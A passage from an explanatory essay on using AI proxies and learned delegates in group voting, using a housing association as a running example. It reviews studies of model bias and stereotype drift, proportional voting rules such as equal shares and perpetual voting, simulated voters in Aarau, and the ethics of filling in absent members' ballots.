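The first part is the squared gap between the two decisions, and the second is the average effort of informing the proxies. If Alice and Bob are both half a unit above the default, they reveal nothing and do better with proxies once the effort of attending exceeds 0.25. If they are both three units above it, the effort of attending has to exceed about 2.1. Proxies therefore save the most effort for people who already agree with the model. A more capable model, or one that is easier to talk to, lowers the threshold and makes proxies worthwhile for people further from the default.

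These results depend on a two-person team that averages its reports. In an association of 100, each report makes up only a hundredth of the average. Extending the same calculation gives a threshold of d² > 50p, so a member would have to be about seven times as far from the default as in the two-person case before they started revealing information. Free-riding among like-minded members would probably get worse too. Under majority rule, telling a proxy more would matter only if it changed a yes to a no or the reverse.

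The model also puts preferences on a single scale, although someone can be close to the default on money and far from it on noise. It gives everyone the same costs, assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's preferences, and lets them withhold information but not lie. Chen, Huang and Luo did not test it on people, who may tell a proxy about themselves because they enjoy the interview.

### Stereotypes as defaults

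The formula uses one default for everyone. A real model's guesses also change with information about which group a person belongs to, so a proxy can drift towards a stereotype as well as towards a general opinion.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), an early voting experiment, shows both kinds of drift. The researchers used votes from 180 university students on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. They had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, two models from 2023, each cast 180 votes on the same projects. At first they told the models only to play a university student in Zurich. Unlike the students, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport, especially bicycle projects. LLaMA-2 preferred cheap projects and projects for children. When students could approve as many projects as they liked, some chose 2 and some chose all 24, whereas GPT-4 usually chose about 5. Yang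 and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's preference for transport came partly from a stereotype of students.

The researchers then gave the models each student's district, interest in nature, culture and transport, and views on the importance of cost. With this information, the correlation between the ranking of projects by GPT-4's votes and the students' ranking rose from 0.39 to 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When everyone had to choose five projects, GPT-4's ballot shared a little over two projects with the student's on average, up from about one and a half.

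But the informed proxies gave too much weight to what they knew. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 gave these projects an even larger share. Yang and colleagues think the students also cared about what other residents wanted. A proxy that knows Ines likes cycling might vote for every bicycle project, even when she would rather vote for a playground for the neighbours' children. The formula cannot describe this error because it only allows a proxy to give too little weight to what it knows.

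#### What models write for identity groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examines how models answer when given little information about a person except their identity. The researchers asked four models from 2023 to answer from the perspective of 16 groups in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 human participants, some of whom wrote as themselves while others imitated a group they did not belong to.

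For several groups, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than like what its members wrote. The researchers used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons per group. On a question about life in American society, 18 comparisons showed this pattern for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The pattern was weaker or absent for some other groups, and it almost disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. One model, writing about immigration as a person with impaired vision, kept mentioning that it could not see the border. Ines's proxy might similarly bring her bad knee into its opinion on the bicycle store.

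Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace the errors to how developers train the models. Online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability, so text that mentions blind people is often written about them rather than by them. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely next words, which favours common answers over unusual ones. Within almost every group, the models' answers varied less than people's. When writing as non-binary people, for example, the models often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, but missed that non-binary people use different pronouns and disagree about what those pronouns mean.

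The researchers also tried two remedies. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name often made the answers more like those of the group's members. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, made the answers more varied, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's.

#### Small differences within groups, large ones between them

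Models can make groups look either more alike or more different than they are. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that groups with substantially different opinions often got very similar answers from a model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found nearly the opposite, with models exaggerating differences between groups. They gave four models people's demographic details and compared the simulated answers with real ones from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. In the American data, people's politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to about 67 per cent. Larger models exaggerated such differences at least as much as the smallest one.

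These results are compatible if a model exaggerates the differences it associates with a group and misses others. Political parties are the clearest case. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models with American survey respondents. The most recent, GPT-6.1 Sol, made the gap between Democrats and Republicans 2.2 times as large as among the respondents. Within each party, the spread of opinions was 41 per cent of the human level. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' healthcare, were also far too closely linked.

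People who disagree with their own group therefore have the most to lose. Suppose Ines, who has a bad knee and lives on the fourth floor, rates the new lift at 20 out of 100 because she worries about the service charge. The model's general default is 50, but its default for people like her is 90. With λ at 0.6, a proxy that drifts towards the general default reports 32, and one that drifts towards the stereotype reports 48. Here, telling the proxy about her knee makes its report less accurate unless she also tells it what she thinks about the lift.

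Adding variety doesn't necessarily help Ines either. Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid party stereotypes mostly made simulated people less consistent. When one model answered repeatedly as the same simulated person, its answers were only 33 to 59 per cent as reliable as a real person's. The researchers' method gives each simulated person stable but randomly chosen disagreements with their party, which makes the simulated population more realistic. It would be useless for a proxy, which has to reflect Ines's own disagreements.

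### Drift during a debate

An agent that starts with the right opinion can lose it when it debates other agents. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) reports three-way debates between a simulated Republican, a simulated Democrat and a default agent with no party. On three of four topics, the default agent leaned towards the Democrat and the Republican moved a long way towards both. Two Republicans debating with a default agent also became more moderate. The researchers then fine-tuned the underlying model to favour Republican views and repeated the debates with the same agent descriptions. The agents' opinions shifted in the same direction as the model's, which is good evidence that the model's own leaning caused the drift.

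In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran similar debates with five models on topics such as gun violence and abortion. Each debate had ten rounds between the opening and closing statements, and another model rated every agent's position from 1 to 7. Republican agents again moved towards the others, even though they were instructed to persuade the neutral agent. Unlike the earlier study, this one also found that agents from the same party could become more extreme together on some topics. Agents in these debates therefore often drift towards the default, but not always.

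The agents in these experiments represented imaginary partisans, some described in a single sentence, and most of the models were small. A proxy with detailed notes on a real person may hold its position better. But checking a proxy's opinion before a meeting doesn't show that it will have the same opinion at the end. On a platform such as Habermolt, the pull toward the model's default opinion could also make different users' opinions sound alike.

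### Whether better information reduces the drift

One reply is that proxies won't have to rely on just a few demographic facts. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for shareholder votes, acknowledges that models can caricature groups but argues that personal context makes them more accurate and less biased. It relies on an earlier version of the interview study by Park and colleagues.

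The revised version of that study supports the argument. Park and colleagues measured eight kinds of distortion in addition to accuracy. Twins built from interviews and surveys were closer to the real participants than demographic twins on seven of the eight, with a median improvement of a little over half the gap.

| Measure | Demographic twins | Interview and survey twins | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
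| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average bias, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The richer twins also agreed with their principals slightly more often than with a prediction based on demographics, by 3.6 percentage points. Twins built from a short paragraph that people wrote about themselves agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. Neither the demographic nor the richest twins had much of a partisan lean, so the leftward drift in the debates may not occur when newer models answer survey questions on their own.

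Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) are less optimistic in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They separate each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. In four public datasets, predicting the average for everybody was more accurate than using a language model's predictions for individuals. Random variation in people's answers explains only part of this result. When people in one dataset answered the same questions twice, 61 per cent of the variance in their deviations was stable. Most of this stable variance was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences.

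Richer descriptions, other models and fine-tuning still left most individual differences in opinion unexplained. In one test, fine-tuning increased the spread of the model's answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread but made the answers worse at predicting these differences. A set of proxies can therefore look as varied as its principals even if many of the proxies misstate their principals' opinions.

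The model did somewhat better on the questions that matter most in a vote. On ten questions about support for particular policies, it recovered about a quarter of the question-specific differences. Park and colleagues' twins, which clearly beat guessing the most common answer, probably did better still. They were built from interviews about people's lives and views on society, whereas more than half of the questions used to build the twins in Ahn and colleagues' main dataset came from personality tests.

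The subject of the information seems to matter as much as the amount. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, studied simulated members of demographic groups. Descriptions based on data from unrelated subjects rarely improved on basic demographics, mostly because the data came from a different population. Descriptions based on earlier survey answers in the same subject area worked better as the number of answers grew. Even the two-hour interviews of Park and colleagues contained direct answers to only about one in ten of the survey questions. For about four in ten, the model could infer an answer from the interview. For the remaining half, it had little to use besides its defaults.

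Ahn and colleagues found that people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of the differences that the model mostly missed. Before the vote on the repair fund, the association could therefore compare each proxy's planned ballot with the model's default and check whether the member had said anything about the fund. If the ballot matches the default and the notes contain nothing relevant, the proxy should ask the member how much they want to pay.

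## Voting rules, minorities and absent voters

Even when every proxy votes exactly as its principal would have, the voting rule can leave some people with nothing. Suppose the housing association can fund ten small, equally priced projects. Sixty members live in the front building and approve the same ten projects there, the A projects. The other forty, including Ines, live in the rear building and approve ten B projects.

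Approval voting funds the ten projects with the most approvals. Every A project has sixty and every B project has forty, so the front building gets all ten. The forty are silenced in the strict sense that the same ten projects would win whatever they approved. Holding ten separate votes with ranked ballots wouldn't help them either, because a rule that follows the majority in pairwise comparisons, such as the Schulze method, would pick an A project each time.

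### The method of equal shares

Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, proposed a rule that gives every voter the same amount of virtual money. They provisionally called it Rule X, but most researchers now call it the *method of equal shares*. With *n* voters and *k* places to fill, each voter starts with 1 unit and each project costs *n*/*k* units, or 100/10 = 10 units in the association. Voters pay only for projects they approve.

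In each round, the rule looks for the project that its supporters can buy with the smallest maximum payment per person. Let bᵢ be the money that voter *i* has left and N(c) the set of voters who approve project *c*. The supporters can buy *c* with a maximum payment of *q* if

Σ_{i ∈ N(c)} min(q, bᵢ) ≥ n/k.

A supporter with less than *q* left pays whatever remains. The rule funds the project with the lowest *q*, collects the payments and repeats until no group of supporters can afford another project.

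An A project costs each of its sixty supporters 10/60, or 1/6 of a unit, while a B project costs each of its forty supporters 1/4. The rule therefore funds six A projects first. By then the front building has spent all its money, although four A projects remain. The forty B supporters still have all of theirs, which buys four B projects.

The forty now have influence as well as projects. If they all now wanted benches instead of the B projects, the association would fund benches.

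The money doesn't always divide evenly. Suppose all 100 members also approve a new gate. It costs each of them only 0.1, so the rule funds it first. The front building can then afford five A projects, with 4 units left over, and the rear building can afford three B projects, with 6 left over. Including the gate, that makes nine projects, and neither building can pay for a tenth. As *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) notes, rules that work this way can't always fill every place, so the association needs a second rule for the last one. If that rule is approval voting, the place goes to the front building.

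*Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (2023) compared voting rules on data from Polkadot, a blockchain network that elects the operators who validate its transactions. It used a related test, *priceability*. Roughly, a result passes if voters with equal budgets could have bought it by paying only for candidates they approve, and the supporters of any rejected candidate would together have no more than the price of a seat left over. Approval voting failed in every election. In more than three quarters of them, the supporters of some rejected candidate had over seven times the price of a seat left over.

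### What a minority can claim

The forty make up 40 per cent of the association, so they might reasonably claim four of the ten projects. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) is a formal test for this kind of claim. A group is *ℓ-cohesive* if it has at least ℓ·n/k members and there are at least ℓ projects that all of them approve. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023) defines a set of winners as satisfying EJR if, for every number ℓ, every ℓ-cohesive group has at least one member who approves ℓ or more of the winners.

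In the association, n/k is 10. The forty are 4-cohesive because there are 4 × 10 of them and they agree on more than four projects. EJR therefore requires that at least one of them approve at least four winners. Their ballots are identical, so at least four B projects must win. By the same reasoning, the sixty are 6-cohesive, so at least six A projects must win. Together these make up the ten winners, so only the equal shares result satisfies EJR. The approval-voting result fails because none of the forty approves any of the winners.

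Two other tests are weaker than EJR. *Justified representation* only requires that a group large enough to claim one project includes someone who approves at least one winner, so nine A projects and one B project would pass. *Proportional justified representation* counts every winner that at least one member of the group approves. Suppose twenty members all want a lift and a bicycle store. Ten of them also approve a bench, and the other ten also approve a hedge. If the association funds the bench and the hedge but neither the lift nor the store, the result passes proportional justified representation because the twenty together approve two winners. It fails EJR because no single member approves both.

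A suspicious member can easily apply a slightly stronger test, EJR+. As *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (2026) defines it, a result fails if some group supporting the same unfunded project is large enough to claim ℓ places, but each person in the group approves fewer than ℓ winners. Ines could pick any losing project and count its supporters who approve no winners. If there are ten or more, the result fails EJR+. She could then count the supporters who approve fewer than two winners and check whether there are twenty or more, and so on.

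None of these tests helps a group of nine whose wishes nobody else shares, because nine people cannot afford a project that costs 10 units. They need a tenth supporter to get anything. Forty people who want forty different things have no claim as a group either. Proportional rules protect minorities that are large enough and agree on something, but everyone else may still have no influence.

#### Who pays for the gate

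EJR also allows results that many people would think unfair. *Proportional Approval Voting*, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, satisfies EJR. The rule gives each voter 1 point for the first winner they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picks the set of winners with the highest total.

Edvard Phragmén, a Swedish rival of Thiele's, published an objection in 1899. Scaled down to the association, his example has five places and one project, the gate, that everybody approves. Seventy-five members also approve four A projects, and the other twenty-five also approve four B projects. Under Thiele's rule, the gate with three A projects and one B project scores 193.75 points, but the gate with all four A projects scores 196.25 and wins, so the twenty-five get only the gate. Equal shares charges everyone 0.2 for the gate, and the remaining money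 buys three A projects and one B project.

The twenty-five voters would have got a B project under Thiele's rule if they had left the gate off their ballots, so a proxy that votes strategically has an obvious incentive to leave it off.

Peters and Skowron describe Thiele's rule as distributing satisfaction, measured by how many winners each voter approves, and Phragmén's rule and equal shares as distributing power. In one of their examples, six voters fill twelve seats. Three of the voters agree on three candidates, and the other three have no candidates in common. Equal power gives each half six seats. Because the first three voters share three of their winners, they end up with four approved winners each, while the others get two each. Thiele's rule gives all six voters three each. Power is closer to influence, but equal influence can produce unequal results, and it is easy to argue for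 equal results. Maximin and the Nash product, two other ways to weigh people's satisfaction, raise the same problem for a pooled agent.

### When ten proxies get it wrong

Now suppose the proxies of ten rear-building members wrongly vote for the A projects, perhaps because the model favors those projects by default, so the count becomes 70 to 30. Under equal shares, each A project costs each supporter 1/7 of a unit, so they can afford seven. Each B project costs each supporter 1/3 of a unit, so they can afford three. The rear building gets one fewer project because of the ten errors. Under approval voting, the A projects go from 60 approvals to 70 and the B projects from 40 to 30. The association still funds the same ten A projects and no B projects, as it did without the errors.

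Under equal shares, losses come in steps. A single wrong ballot would leave the B projects with 39 supporters, who have enough units for three projects with 9 left over, while the 61 apparent A supporters have enough for six with 1 left over. If approval voting fills the last place, one error has the same effect as ten. A group just above a threshold therefore depends heavily on every proxy, while a group of 48 could have eight errors and still keep its fourth project.

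Equal shares protects the forty from errors in other people's proxies, but not from errors in their own. If all sixty proxies in the front building submitted blank ballots, the forty would still have 40 units, and nobody else could spend them.

### Fair shares over many decisions

Many decisions, such as whether the association installs a lift, have only one winning option. A minority can still get a fair share over time if the association gives more weight this year to people who lost last year. Lackner and Maly (2021) study rules of this kind in *Perpetual Voting*. Voters approve options in a series of decisions, and the rule picks each winner using the current ballots and the history of earlier decisions, but no information about future ones.

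A *dry spell* is a run of consecutive decisions in which a voter approves none of the winners, and a rule has *bounded dry spells* if it limits their length for every voter. The limit may be too long to help much. Under a rule called Perpetual Reset, a voter's weight goes up by 1 after every loss and returns to 1 after a win. Lackner and Maly report that the longest possible dry spell under this rule is 2n − 3 decisions, where n is the number of voters. In a group of 100 that votes once a year, a member could go 197 years without approving a winner.

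*Quota compliance* compares the number of winning options a voter approved with the number expected from the voter's support. A voter's support in one decision is the share of the electorate that approves the most popular option the voter also approves. The voter's quota is the sum of this support over all decisions so far. The outcome complies with the quota if the number of winning options the voter approved is at least the quota rounded down and at most the quota rounded up.

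Perpetual Consensus is one voting rule that meets these standards. Each of the *n* voters starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. After each decision, every voter gains 1, and the *m* supporters of the winning option who had positive weight each lose *n/m*. If two voters always want A and one always wants B, A wins two of every three decisions and B wins the other.

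| Decision | Weights before | Total weight for A and B | Winner | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 and 1 | A | 0.5, 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 1 and 2 | B | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 and 0 | A | 1, 1, 1 |

After A, B, A, the weights return to their starting values and the cycle repeats. The two A voters have a quota of 3 × 2/3 = 2 and have won twice, while the B voter has a quota of 1 and has won once. Because the cycle begins and ends with A, the B voter's longest dry spell is two decisions. Under approval voting, A would win every time.

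The same rule would help the thirty upper-floor members whose seventy neighbours always vote alike. If the two sides disagreed in the same way every time, the thirty would win 30 decisions out of 100. A roof repair that everybody wants wouldn't use up their turn, because if all the weights are positive, each member gives up 100/100 = 1, exactly what they receive.

However, the rule treats every decision as equally important, so the thirty could win the vote on the colour of the bins and then lose the one on the lift. Lackner and Maly mention an alternative, *storable votes*, which lets people save votes for the decisions they care about most but requires them to plan ahead and guess what others will do.

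### Learned delegates for absent voters

Voting rules that take past decisions into account depend on people turning up. Perpetual Consensus gives an absent voter 1 extra unit of weight per decision and never deducts any, because they approve nothing. A member who misses ten votes comes back with ten extra units, even if they liked all ten results. They can then outweigh several members who attended every time.

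To fix this, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, gave each absent voter a delegate that had learned from the voter's earlier ballots. Each delegate acts for one person and can't pass the vote on. The delegates are much simpler than a language model. Every option has five features, such as cost or feasibility, which form a vector *x*. Voter *i* gives these features weights Wᵢ and approves an option if

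⟨x, Wᵢ⟩ + noise > τᵢ,

where ⟨x, Wᵢ⟩ is the weighted sum of the features and τᵢ is the voter's threshold. The delegate estimates Wᵢ and τᵢ with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers, and approves the options that exceed the estimated threshold.

The voters were simulated too. In each of 100 runs, 20 voters made 50 decisions with five options each. Fourteen voters belonged to a majority group with similar weights and six to a minority group, and a typical ballot approved about two options. The researchers compared full turnout, partial turnout with blank ballots for absent voters, and partial turnout with delegates. They did this for four rules:

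- Approval voting ignores the past.
- Perpetual Consensus adjusts weights as described above.
- Perpetual Quota favours options whose supporters are furthest below their quotas.
- Perpetual Phragmén divides a "load" of 1 among the supporters of each winner and favours options whose supporters carry little load so far.

Shah and colleagues measured dry spells, quota compliance and inequality. To measure inequality, they split 1 unit of credit for each decision equally among the voters who approve the winner. The *Gini influence coefficient* is 0 if everyone has the same total credit and approaches 1 as a few voters collect nearly all of it. In the example with three voters, it is 0 after a cycle of Perpetual Consensus and 1/3 under approval voting. Despite its name, the coefficient doesn't measure how much voters change outcomes, since a voter who happens to like every winner collects credit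 without affecting any decision.

#### Effects on fairness

Blank ballots made dry spells longer and credit less equal under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota. Perpetual Phragmén did better, because its dry spells also became longer but credit became slightly more equal. Its credit had been much less equal to begin with, however, than under the other two rules with a memory. Approval voting sometimes became fairer, probably because the minority could win when enough majority members were away.

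Delegates removed most of the damage. Dry spells and inequality were slightly higher on average than at full turnout, but the difference was usually not significant. This held until voters missed more than about half of the decisions, which left delegates with too few ballots to learn from.

In Shah and colleagues' detailed results, absence had little effect on quota compliance, which weakens their conclusion that delegates improve it. Under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, compliance was slightly lower with delegates than at full turnout. The researchers suspect that absence did little harm because both groups were equally likely to miss a vote. In a real building, people with bad knees may miss more meetings than their neighbours, and a delegate would help them most.

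#### How accurate the delegates were

Shah and colleagues report *overlap*, the share of decisions in which the result with delegates matched either the result at full turnout or the result with blank ballots. Overlap rose when delegates had more decisions to learn from and fell when voters were noisier or more often absent. The researchers don't report how often a delegate's ballot matched the one its voter would have cast.

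This measure is generous, because a delegate that always submitted a blank ballot would reproduce the partial-turnout result every time and score 100 per cent. Overlap can show that delegates rarely produce a surprising winner, but counting only matches with the full-turnout result would better test whether they represent voters.

The simulation also gives the delegates an unusual advantage, because the voters follow a formula and the delegates fit that same formula to the voters' past choices. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences change and that people influence each other. If Ines votes for cheap projects for ten years, then inherits money and changes her mind, her delegate will keep voting for cheap projects until it has enough new ballots to learn from.

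### Fifty thousand simulated voters

In *Generative AI voting* (2024), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras used data from real voters to describe each voter to a language model, then had the model fill in a ballot. The journal version (2026) reports more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections.

These 363 elections come from only a few sets of human choices. The researchers used surveys on the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and a survey and an actual vote from City Idea, a 2023 budgeting campaign in the Swiss town of Aarau. They combined these with different models, ballot formats, voting rules and amounts of personal information, and counted each combination as an election. Most of the simulated voters were Americans choosing between two candidates. Only 3,030 of them filled in ballots for the Aarau vote.

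That vote was a good test of equal shares because the town used the method. Residents distributed 10 points among at least three of 33 projects, which shared a budget of 50,000 francs. Of the 1,703 voters, 505 had given the researchers enough information for a simulation.

The six language models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. All are now old, and the researchers didn't fine-tune any of them. A small neural network trained on the voters' characteristics served as a benchmark.

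#### Matching people and matching results

Majumdar and colleagues compared a person's ballot with the model's by checking how often the two matched on pairs of options where the person preferred one to the other.

| Vote | Options | Average match with the person |
|---|---|---|
| American presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau vote | 33 | 5.7% |

The low figures partly reflect a demanding measure, but random guessing would score about as well. If a person approves some of 33 projects and a model approves three at random, the model will reproduce an average of 8.5 per cent of the person's preferences between approved and unapproved projects (3/33 × 30/32). If it approves two of five at random, the figure is 30 per cent. The comparison is rough because the study averages over several ballot formats, but it suggests that the models could predict very little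 about how individuals in Aarau would vote. GPT-4o Mini did best of the six, and the neural network did slightly better than that.

The models were also less consistent than people when the ballot format changed. When Majumdar and colleagues compared different ballots from the same voter, people's choices agreed 97.1 per cent of the time and GPT-4o Mini's 74.3 per cent. Part of that gap is artificial because, for the actual vote, the researchers derived people's approval and single-choice ballots from the points each person had given, so those ballots were unlikely to differ.

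The winners chosen by simulated and human ballots matched much better than the ballots themselves did. With equal shares or Phragmén's rule, the winners agreed 69.9 per cent of the time on average. This was 31.6 per cent higher than with *utilitarian greedy*, the usual method in participatory budgeting, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes agreement easier, but its agreement was still 22.8 per cent higher when the researchers counted the same number of winners for both methods.

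#### Bringing back the missing votes

The researchers then removed some human voters from the Aarau data and replaced them with simulated ones. Let C₀ be the match with the full-turnout result when these voters are missing, and C₁ the match when models vote in their place. The *recovery* is

(C₁ − C₀)/(1 − C₀).

If missing voters reduce the match to 80 per cent and the models raise it to 90, the recovery is 50 per cent.

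Majumdar and colleagues removed three groups that seemed likely to abstain: people with little political engagement, few digital skills or low trust. With equal shares, GPT-3.5 recovered up to 50 per cent more of the lost match for people with low engagement than for the same number of randomly chosen voters. It needed to represent only 94 of the 126 people with low engagement. The advantage was about 40 per cent for people with few digital skills and 25 per cent for people with low trust. On average, the proportional rules recovered 7.5 per cent more than utilitarian greedy.

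These effects are small when counted in projects. With all the models' votes added, GPT-3.5 corrected the outcome for two or three projects per group, the same number under equal shares as under utilitarian greedy. In the Aarau survey with five projects, removing the likely abstainers didn't change the equal-shares result, so there was nothing for a model to correct.

The researchers chose the "abstainers" from 252 people who had voted on a town budget and completed two surveys about it, because checking a simulated ballot requires a real one. These people are probably not much like real abstainers.

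#### Why equal shares was more stable

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the stability of equal shares to the prices of the projects. If 1,703 voters share 50,000 francs equally, each has about 29 francs. The cheapest project in Aarau cost 500 francs, so 18 supporters could pay for it. A 25,000-franc water playground needed 852 supporters. A cheap project with a hundred supporters will usually win even if many of them stay at home, because each remaining voter then has a larger share of the budget.

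The researchers also removed randomly chosen voters and counted how many projects entered or left the set of winners.

| Voters removed | Changes with equal shares | Changes with utilitarian greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.59 |
| 85% | 2.45 | 4.82 |

The paper recommends caution with this comparison because equal shares had many more winners. With the same number of winners, equal shares was still more stable, but by a much smaller margin.

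Project costs could also explain how the models matched so much of the result while getting individual ballots wrong. If cheap projects win under almost any set of ballots, a model can pick those winners without any information about the voters. The study doesn't distinguish this from accurate representation of voters. One way to do so would be to count random ballots with the same rule and see how many of the actual winners they produce.

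Equal shares is not always more stable either. In the association, ten wrong ballots changed its result but not the approval-voting result. All the projects there cost the same, and the forty had exactly enough money for their four, whereas Aarau had many cheap projects with more support than they needed. Stability is also doubtful as a goal by itself, since the most stable rule would ignore the ballots. The better argument for equal shares is that a group needs only its fair share of voters to get something, so its members keep their influence even when the rest of the electorate is large, absent or wrongly simulated.

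### Staying away on purpose

One objection to filling in missing ballots is that a predicted ballot isn't a vote. Ines's neighbour Marek may have stayed away because he doesn't care about the projects, wants to leave the decision to the people they affect, or thinks the vote is a sham. Even if a model predicted perfectly which projects he would have approved, casting that ballot for him could still go against his wishes.

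Shah and colleagues reject the view that absent voters have given up their votes and agreed to whatever the others decide, because people also miss votes due to illness, emergencies and barriers outside their control. Majumdar and colleagues limit their proposal to people who intend to take part but face obstacles. They say they don't advocate replacing people who choose not to vote, for whom they consider representation by AI irrelevant and perhaps unwelcome.

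This distinction is sensible, but it can't be drawn from their data. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), an overview that includes the Aarau work, lists low engagement, low digital literacy and low trust as reasons why people abstain. Poor digital skills are clearly an obstacle, but low trust could be either an obstacle or a reason to boycott the vote. The survey's trust questions, asked after the vote, were whether people accepted the result and felt they had influenced it. Someone who answers no to both may not want a machine to keep them in the process.

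An AI proxy can defeat its principal's purpose by voting accurately. Suppose a decision is valid only if at least 50 of the 100 members vote. Forty-five support a new façade, thirty oppose it, and twenty-five don't care and stay at home. The opponents lose by 45 to 30 if they vote, but if they stay away, only 45 people vote and the proposal fails. Proxies that automatically voted against the façade for all thirty opponents would make the decision valid, and the proposal would pass.

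Predicting the votes of people who abstain out of deference causes a different problem. A member on the ground floor may slightly prefer a garden to a lift but leave the choice to people who have to climb the stairs. On an approval ballot, her weak preference would count as much as Ines's strong one. The more people abstain for this reason, the more their predicted votes could outweigh the votes of those who care.

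But leaving the ballots blank also affects the outcome. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* makes the familiar point that low participation gives small, motivated groups too much say. In perpetual voting, the rule has to specify how absence affects a voter's weight, and treating absence as dissatisfaction rewards people for not attending. The objection is therefore stronger against filling in ballots without asking than against letting members decide beforehand how their absence will be counted.

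A member could instruct the proxy to vote, to abstain, or to stay out of the count so as not to help reach the minimum turnout. Perpetual Consensus could handle declared abstentions by leaving those members' weights unchanged and setting *n* to the number of participants. For members who have given no instruction, a blank ballot seems safer than a predicted vote, because wrongly omitting a member's vote is a smaller error than voting in the name of someone who may have refused.

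### What simulated voters cannot show

A simulation can easily compare voting rules thousands of times, with the right answer known in advance. This is a good way to find flaws in a rule, such as Perpetual Consensus giving too much weight to people who return after a long absence. It is much less useful for predicting how people will behave once they have delegates.

The most important unknown is probably turnout. Shah and colleagues fix the chance that a voter is absent at the same level with and without delegates, but people may stop attending if they know a delegate will vote for them. Delegates would then have fewer new ballots to learn from, and in the simulation they do badly when voters are almost always absent. Delegates that work well at 30 per cent absence could therefore help raise absence to a level at which they no longer work well.

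Simulated voters also accept every result. Perpetual voting is meant to keep minorities involved by giving them a win from time to time, but whether the thirty upper-floor members would be satisfied with three wins in ten depends on which three they get. Their neighbours would have to accept losing a vote in which they had a clear majority, which may be harder if some of the ballots against them came from delegates.

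Neither study can show how real abstainers would have voted. An association could learn a little about this from one real decision. Before the count, it could seal the predicted ballots of its absent members, then phone a random sample of those members and ask how they would vote and whether they want to vote at all. Comparing their answers with the sealed ballots would measure the accuracy of the predictions, which Shah and colleagues do not report, and it would do so for real abstainers, not simulated ones. The second question would show how many of the members who answered the phone had stayed away on purpose.

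## One agent acting for many principals

The housing association has only one roof, and a single agent is negotiating with the roofing firms for all 100 members. With no ballots to count, the agent has to judge whether each offer is better for the members as a group than the alternatives, so it needs a single objective. The objective of a pooled agent combines the members' preferences into one decision, as a voting rule does when it turns ballots into a budget, but members can read the voting rule and may never see the objective.

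Suppose the agent can get three deals. Deal X is cheap but brings months of noise to the upper floors. Deal Y costs a little more but keeps the mornings quiet. Deal Z costs much more, but the builders finish in three weeks. Seventy members care mostly about the price, and the thirty upstairs care mostly about the noise. Economists use a number called *utility* to represent how good an option is for a person. At the disagreement point, everyone's utility is zero.

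### Three objectives

Let uᵢ(a) be member *i*'s utility from deal *a*, and dᵢ that member's utility if there is no deal. The agent could choose the deal with the highest *sum of utilities*,

Σᵢ uᵢ(a).

It could instead follow *maximin* and choose the deal that is best for whoever does worst, which means maximising

minᵢ uᵢ(a).

Or it could maximise the *Nash product*, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people:

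Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ).

The Nash product multiplies together every member's gain over dᵢ, the member's payoff without a deal. It applies only to deals that leave nobody worse off than dᵢ. With 100 members the product is enormous, so the table gives its hundredth root, which ranks the deals in the same order.

| Deal | Utility for each of the 70 | Utility for each of the 30 | Sum | Nash product (hundredth root) | Lowest utility |
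|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | **700** | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 8 | 3 | 650 | **5.96** | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 500 | 5 | **5** |

The sum picks X, the Nash product picks Y and maximin picks Z.

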